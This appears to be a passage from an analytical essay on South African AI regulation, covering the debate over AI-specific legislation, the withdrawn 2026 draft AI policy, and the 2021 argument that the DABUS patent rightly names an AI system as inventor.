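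African AI policy has developed since the survey. The African Union published a continental AI strategy in July 2024. Egypt, Rwanda, Mauritius and Zambia had adopted national AI policies by May 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). Of those four countries, only Rwanda was in the study. Adopting a policy does not by itself fill the legislative gap that the researchers found, because a policy is not a statute.

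### Amend the old laws or write a new one

In a 2024 report, Bottomley considered whether Kenya and South Africa should fill that gap with AI-specific ("sui generis") legislation. Thaldar and Paul Ogendi were the principal investigators, and a research centre at Strathmore University in Kenya funded the work. The South African part came from a master's dissertation by Theshaya Naidoo, which they had supervised.

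The report's answer was to amend existing laws. Bottomley argued that South Africa already had rules on personal data, automated decisions, defective products and electronic contracts, and that Parliament could adapt them faster and more cheaply than it could write a new statute. AI also changes so quickly that a law written for it might soon be out of date. For South Africa he recommended, among other things:

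- guidelines to help consumers recognise and deal with faults in AI products
- monitoring of AI medical devices after they go into use
- clearer rules for contracts whose terms an AI system has changed
- a real examination of patent applications, with a statement in the Patents Act that AI cannot be an inventor, the opposite of what Thaldar had argued in 2021

The points about cost and speed are reasonable, but some of the others are weaker. Bottomley wrote that few people understand AI, so public consultation on a new statute might not reflect the public's interests, but the same would be true of consultation on amendments. He also relied on the principle that a specific law prevails over a general one. This would let an AI statute override older laws where they conflicted, which is not a good reason to avoid one. He warned that a separate statute could fragment the law, but he described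 the existing rules as already fragmented.

His Kenyan examples also don't show how the industry would react to safety rules for AI products, because they concern bills that would have controlled who could work in the field. The president rejected a bill to license people working in information technology after the industry objected. A community of more than 2,500 AI practitioners and others opposed a similar bill for robotics and AI in 2023.

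On 10 April 2025, Thaldar took the case against AI-specific legislation to a wider audience in an article for The Star, *Not the time for drafting AI legislation just yet* (Thaldar, 2025). He called AI "the beating heart of a progressive future" and hoped it would speed up economic growth and help South Africa overcome the inequalities of its past. He wrote that putting resources into an AI statute "right now" was a misstep because overregulation could hold the technology back. He objected to the timing, which leaves room for a statute later.

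He was answering Sizwe Snail ka Mtuze and Masego Morige, who had argued in *Towards Drafting Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation in South Africa* that a dedicated law was overdue. By his account, they feared that the country would fall behind Europe, with its AI Act, and China. They also wanted to turn constitutional values such as transparency and fairness into specific rules for AI, suited to South African conditions, so that the technology would not worsen bias or erode privacy. Another version of the article, *Not the time for drafting AI legislation* (Cape Argus, 2025), says that Theshaya Naidoo's dissertation at first seems to lean the same way, because she had shown how poorly existing laws dealt with AI.

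The comparison with Europe and China is not a strong argument, since a country can fall behind by copying a law that doesn't suit it. The argument from rights is better, and Bottomley's own findings support part of it. He noted, for example, that a person harmed by an AI product must prove it was defective, which few consumers could do with a system whose workings even experts cannot follow. Both sides therefore think the law needs to change, but they disagree about how urgent this is and whether Parliament should use one statute or many.

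### The 2026 draft policy

The government was already leaning towards Thaldar's position. In October 2025, *SA's AI policy refuses to take the human out of the machine* (Schutters, 2025) reported that the planned national AI policy put flexibility ahead of legislation. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published the draft for comment on 10 April 2026, a year after Thaldar's article. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) described it as a roadmap of principles and priorities to inform later laws, with no binding rules yet. The draft warned against regulating too much too early, but it also proposed a central government body to coordinate departments' work.

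The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the 86-page document after 16 days, on 26 April, and apologised (Business Report, 2026). The drafters had used generative AI, and the reference list contained what Malatsi called "various fictitious sources", according to TimesLIVE's *The jagged frontier of AI and law* (2026).

Thaldar's own project had a similar but smaller problem. Bottomley disclosed that he used ChatGPT to produce early drafts of the 2024 report and to polish the final text. His list of authorities gives the EU's AI Act the wrong regulation number and dates it to June 2023, a year before the EU adopted it. The law is real, unlike the sources in the government's draft, and it is unclear whether ChatGPT or a person made the errors.

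Lawyers responded differently to the withdrawal. Lucien Pierce, a technology lawyer quoted by Africa Legal, thought the policy itself was well considered and suited to South Africa, and expected a new version to take six to twelve months. In *The hallucinatory irony of it all*, Venolan Naidoo and Danelle Plaatjies (2026) advised organisations not to wait for AI laws before managing the risks, because statutes such as the Protection of Personal Information Act already applied to AI tools. Thaldar's argument also starts from the premise that existing law applies to AI.

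The law firm Michalsons says South Africa will have no standalone AI Act and will instead regulate high-risk uses sector by sector under existing laws. Bottomley recommended a similar approach in 2024, but there is no evidence that his report or Thaldar's article influenced the government.

A researcher named Olorunju has argued for binding rules instead. IT-Online reported that she considers existing legislation, ethical principles and self-regulation insufficient. Principles do not have the force of law, and companies that regulate themselves can pick the ones easiest to follow. She believes the state has a duty to close the gaps with enforceable laws.

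Her criticism of self-regulation applies more to a policy without binding rules than to the proposal from Thaldar's group, which wants to amend statutes that courts already enforce. Her point about gaps is harder for the group to answer, because its approach works only if Parliament and several ministries make the amendments. They might not, given that the health minister missed the court's deadline for new sex-selection rules.

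## The 2021 article with Meshandren Naidoo on AI as an inventor

### A patent for a food container

On 28 July 2021 South Africa's patent office published the first patent in the world to name an AI system as the inventor. The system is DABUS, short for "device for the autonomous bootstrapping of unified sentience". Stephen Thaler, the American entrepreneur who built DABUS, owns the patent. The invention is an interlocking food container, based on fractal geometry, that robots can easily grasp and stack.

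Thaler had earlier credited another of his machines with designing a cross-bristle toothbrush, but named himself as the inventor on that patent. For the container, he and Ryan Abbott of the University of Surrey filed applications in many countries, naming only the machine as the inventor. The European and American patent offices had refused their applications before South Africa accepted one.

South Africa's acceptance is weak evidence about the law, because the office carries out only a formal examination, checking that an application's papers are in order, and it gave no reasons. Many intellectual property lawyers called the grant an oversight, but the law firm Adams & Adams was less critical in its *AI as Inventor Article*. Thaler had applied through the Patent Cooperation Treaty, under which a single international application can lead to patents in many countries. The firm thought that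 the treaty and the office's own earlier directives had apparently barred the registrar from asking him to prove his right to apply. Either way, as Shchetynin, Usta and Khan (2026) point out in *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions*, the office made no substantive decision on whether an AI system can be an inventor.

Meshandren Naidoo was among the first to defend the grant. He was then a doctoral fellow at the University of KwaZulu-Natal, writing about the gaps that AI inventors expose in patent law, and worked for LexisNexis as a legal researcher and editor. In an article that TechCentral republished on 5 August 2021, he accepted that the office might have made a mistake. But he argued that the grant fitted four policy documents from 2018 to 2021 in which the government sought more innovation, and that it might prove to be "a strategic masterclass". He offered no evidence that the office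 had considered these policies. He later worked with Thaldar on the healthcare recommendations and the survey of twelve countries.

The full legal defence, *AI inventorship*, appeared on 29 November 2021 as a three-page commentary in the South African Journal of Science. In it, Thaldar and Naidoo (2021) argue that the decision was right in law "whether intentional or not". This is a good answer to the point about formal examination, because an office can reach the correct result without thinking about it. But they end by calling the decision "bold" in view of the foreign precedents, which implies that the office made a deliberate choice when it may not have.

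### Whether "him" can mean a machine

The Patents Act of 1978 does not define "inventor". It allows an application by the inventor or by another person "acquiring from him the right to apply". The Interpretation Act extends "him" to women, but on a literal reading the word does not cover a machine. The American patent office had relied on similar pronouns in its own statute.

Thaldar and Naidoo reply that South African courts interpret statutes in light of their purpose. The Act contains little about its aims beyond providing for the grant of patents, so they turn to the government's 2018 intellectual property policy, which lists innovation, research and economic growth among the purposes of intellectual property rights. The policy came 40 years after the Act, but they consider its purposes timeless. They reason that if AI systems can invent, allowing patents on those inventions serves these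 purposes, so "inventor" should include AI.

The Act's wording is a bigger obstacle than the article suggests. The article discusses only the word "him", but the Act also refers to "any other person" and "any person other than the inventor", which imply that the inventor is a person too. Christopher Mhangwane and David Cochrane of the law firm Spoor & Fisher consider this clear. FICPI, an international federation of patent attorneys, acknowledged that such phrases might support a human-only reading but noted that nothing in the Act or case law requires it. No South African court has settled the matter, so a broader reading that includes AI remains arguable.

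The policy also gives weaker support for AI inventorship than it appears to. Its main objective, which Mupangavanhu (2025) quotes in *Generative AI and South Africa's intellectual property law*, is to promote innovation by "enabling creators and inventors to reach their full potential", which describes people better than machines. There is also little reason to recognise a machine as an inventor if patents exist to reward labour or to protect an expression of someone's personality, two other theories that Shchetynin and colleagues describe.

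A machine does not need an incentive either. Mupangavanhu sets out the economic theory that a temporary monopoly encourages people to invest in inventions and disclose them. Thaler can respond to that encouragement, although DABUS cannot. Abbott told Managing IP, for its report *DABUS*, that the grant was a step towards encouraging people and companies to make and use AI for valuable innovations. The purposive argument therefore still supports patenting what AI invents.

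The article is less successful as a case for naming the AI as the inventor. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that an applicant can patent an AI-generated invention by naming a human inventor, and may add that this person directed the AI to generate it. This gives the owner the same incentive without requiring the law to recognise a machine as an inventor. But the named person may have contributed very little, and one critic cited by Shchetynin and colleagues says the ruling reduces naming an inventor to a legal fiction.

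Chijioke Okorie shared the concern about accuracy, writing in The IPKat's *Artificial Intelligence system as inventor in South African patent application* (2021) that naming a human would be factually incorrect if an AI system was responsible for the invention. But Okorie thought that Thaldar and Naidoo, whose argument was public before the journal printed it, had asked why the law grants patents when they should also have asked why it requires applicants to name an inventor. Okorie suggested that society may want someone who can answer for the choices made in inventing and for any harm that results.

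The question is a good one, but the suggested answer is doubtful. Under South African consumer law, for example, suppliers are liable for a defective product, whoever invented it. A simpler answer is that the right to apply for a patent belongs first to the inventor, so the patent office needs to know who that is. This answer is a bigger problem for Thaldar and Naidoo, because they then have to explain how Thaler obtained the right.

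In *DABUS gains territory in South Africa and Australia* (2021), Desmond Oriakhogba, then a senior lecturer at the University of Venda, asked whether recognising AI inventors without first reforming the law would undermine "the foundational concept of human inventorship" and intellectual property law's focus on human creation and agency. He also asked whether the South African patent could withstand judicial scrutiny. Mupangavanhu likewise reads the Act as assuming a human mind behind every invention, and treats this as one of the checks that balance the interests of patent owners and users. Mupangavanhu does, however, want the rules changed to make room for AI inventions.

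Thaldar and Naidoo can reply that legislators in 1978 were not thinking about AI, so their assumption that inventors were human does little to show that the Act excludes AI inventors. But Thaldar wants the Act to cover something Parliament did not have in mind, while in the genome-editing dispute he argues that a ban written with cloning in mind should not apply to embryo editing. Both readings favour new technology, but a court that accepted his argument about embryo editing might hesitate to accept the one about AI.

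The whole argument also depends on the assumption that DABUS really invented the container. Thaldar and Naidoo treat the patent application as showing this, but it only records what Thaler asserted, which South Africa's patent office did not test. The assumption matters less to the general question, because AI systems have since become much more capable. Shchetynin and colleagues mention The AI Scientist, a language-model system whose paper passed peer review for a machine-learning workshop in 2025.

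### How Thaler could own the invention

The European Patent Office refused Thaler's applications in January 2020, partly because inventors have rights under European patent law, and a machine cannot hold them because it is not a legal person. The machine also could not transfer any right to Thaler.

Thaldar and Naidoo answer with the example of an inventor who dies before applying for a patent. The executor may apply and the estate will own the patent, but the application must still name the dead person as the inventor. The named inventor therefore need not be able to hold rights when the application is made. The example also shows that the right can pass by operation of law, without the inventor signing it over.

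This refutes the broad claim that every named inventor must be a legal person at the time of filing. But it helps Thaler less than it seems to, because the dead inventor was a person when he or she made the invention, and so had a right that could pass to the estate. The Act refers to acquiring the right to apply "from" the inventor, and it is hard to see what Thaler could have acquired from DABUS, a machine that never had any rights.

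Thaldar and Naidoo fill this gap with a rule of property law. The owner of a thing normally owns its fruits, as the owner of a tree owns the apples. Thaler owns DABUS, and the invention is a fruit of DABUS, so Thaler owns the invention. They add that the Act requires an applicant who is not the inventor to prove "title or authority" but does not require the title to come from an assignment, a document in which the inventor signs over the rights.

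Abbott made a similar argument in the English Court of Appeal in 2021, relying on the related doctrine of accession, which also comes from Roman law. Lord Justice Arnold rejected it. He held that the doctrine gives the owner of a tangible thing any new tangible thing it produces, but that an invention is intangible and no rule of law extended the doctrine to intangible things. According to WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, the UK Supreme Court took the same view in December 2023.

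English rulings do not bind South African courts, which could develop their own rule to cover inventions. But Thaldar's later view that a laboratory can own a copy of a genome sequence, though not the sequence itself, would not help him persuade them to do so. An invention is closer to the sequence than to the copy, since a patent protects the idea for a container rather than any particular container. The fruits rule is therefore the weakest step in the 2021 article.

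The point about assignment is stronger. The patent regulations allow "an assignment or other proof" that satisfies the registrar. FICPI thought that if Thaler had applied directly in South Africa instead of through the treaty, the patent office might have accepted an affidavit that he owned and controlled DABUS. Even then, a court could still find that owning the machine gave him no right to the invention.

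When Mhangwane and Cochrane of Spoor & Fisher examined Thaler's application, they found that someone had struck out the words on the standard form stating that the applicant had acquired the right by assignment from the inventor, and had put nothing in their place. The international application included a declaration identifying DABUS as the inventor, but no declaration of Thaler's entitlement to apply.

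A 2009 directive from the patent office excuses some treaty applicants from filing an assignment, for instance when the same applicant is named on both the international application and the earlier one it is based on. Spoor & Fisher argue that these applicants must still offer some proof of title, because the Act requires it and the office has no power to waive it. According to Okorie, the section on treaty applications exempts them from several of the ordinary filing rules, but not from the rule on proof of title. This supports the firm's objection, though Adams & Adams read the registrar's powers differently. This particular patent may therefore be invalid even if Thaldar and Naidoo are right that an AI system can be an inventor.

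Mhangwane and Cochrane summed up their view in TechCentral in December 2022, under the headline "South Africa was wrong to patent an AI's 'invention'". They thought that recognising an AI as an inventor would take a change in the law, but they did not reject the idea.

### The Australian judgment and its reversal

On 30 July 2021, two days after the South African patent was published, Justice Beach of the Australian Federal Court ruled for Thaler in a case about the same container. He reasoned that "inventor", like "dishwasher", can mean a person or a thing that does the job. He found nothing in Australia's Patents Act that excluded machines, and said excluding them would leave their inventions unprotected, contrary to the Act's aim of promoting innovation. He held that Thaler could own the invention because Thaler owned and controlled DABUS.

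The judge also dealt with the American objection that inventing requires a mental act. He thought defining thought as something that happens in a human brain avoided the question.

Thaldar and Naidoo relied heavily on this judgment. They borrowed its purposive reading and its use of property law, and wrote that it had "vindicated" the South African decision. They also stressed that the two countries' laws were similar, since neither defined "inventor" or made assignment the only route to a patent.

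The vindication lasted less than nine months. On 13 April 2022, after considering the legislation's history and Parliament's intention, the Full Federal Court held that an inventor must be a natural person, meaning a human being. In November the High Court of Australia refused Thaler permission to appeal, saying that his case was not a suitable one for deciding the questions of principle he wanted to raise.

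Justice Beach's reasons could still persuade a South African court, which was never bound by either Australian ruling. The dead-inventor example and the principle of purposive interpretation do not depend on his judgment. But the similarity between the two countries' statutes now weakens the article's case, because if it made the first judgment a good guide to South African law, it should do the same for the appeal ruling. Thaldar and Naidoo would need to show that South African courts give more weight to a statute's purpose than Australian courts do, but their article only contrasts the purposive approach with the literal American one.

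### Why DABUS is not a person

Thaldar and Naidoo distinguish between a legal subject, such as a person or company, which can have rights and duties, and a legal object, which people can own. They say DABUS is an object with the unusual ability to invent. Recognising it as an inventor acknowledges this ability but gives it no rights. Managing IP, in its report on the grant, quoted Thaler as saying that DABUS is "sentient and develops ideas", a claim Thaldar and Naidoo do not make.

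They use a dachshund to show how flexible this category can be. The dog is a legal object, but its owner may not treat it inhumanely. It cannot inherit, but its owner can set up a trust that inherits the estate and pays for its care. Even historic buildings get special protection. The law could likewise have special rules for AI without making it a legal person.

The example works for that purpose, but it gives less support to the case for the patent. Rules against cruelty govern how people treat a dog, and a trust lets people provide for it. Neither makes the dog the source of a right that somebody else acquires, which is the role an inventor has under the Patents Act.

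Thaldar and Naidoo leave open whether AI might become a person one day. They give two possible grounds, moral and economic, but don't recommend personhood on either. On the moral ground, an AI system that became self-conscious would deserve at least the moral status of the higher animals, but to rank with humans it would probably also need the full range of human emotions and the ability to form relationships. On the economic ground, it might be useful to let an AI system hold its own rights and duties, with a human board managing its affairs as directors manage a company. A company has no feelings, so an AI system could become a person on economic grounds without meeting the moral test.

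*Situating Liability for Patent Infringement by Artificial Intelligence Systems in South Africa* (Mukwevho and Oriakhogba, 2024) cites the article for the view that a self-conscious AI should have the same moral standing as humans. This overstates the article's position, since Thaldar and Naidoo require considerably more than self-consciousness for equality with humans.

### The patent in 2026

Thaler has had little success elsewhere. In the United States, a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that inventors must be natural persons. The American patent office replaced its guidance on AI in November 2025 but kept that rule, and now treats AI as a tool that people use. The European Patent Office's appeal board dismissed his appeals in December 2021, but said it knew of no case law preventing the owner or user of a machine from naming himself as the inventor. Another of his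 European applications was still under examination when Shchetynin and colleagues wrote in 2026.

Canada refused to patent the food container in 2025. Its patent commissioner reasoned that Thaler had no inventor to represent because DABUS could not be one. In September 2026, Singh, Sareen and Joshi reported in *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions* that patent law in the United States, the European Union and India still required a human inventor.

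In 2024 Mukwevho and Oriakhogba described South Africa as the only country to have granted a patent on an application naming an AI inventor, and it was still the exception in the 2026 survey by Shchetynin and colleagues. No court appears to have ruled on the patent, and it is unclear whether Thaler has paid the renewal fees to keep it in force. Under section 61 of the Patents Act, anyone may apply to revoke the patent, including on the ground that Thaler was not entitled to apply for it. A challenger could probably win on the missing proof of title alone, without the court having to decide whether an AI system can be an inventor.

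Parliament could decide the question instead. TRIPS, the main international agreement on intellectual property, has no rule on what kind of inventor a country must recognise, so, as Mupangavanhu notes, its members are free to choose. In 2024, Bottomley recommended using this freedom to exclude AI inventors.
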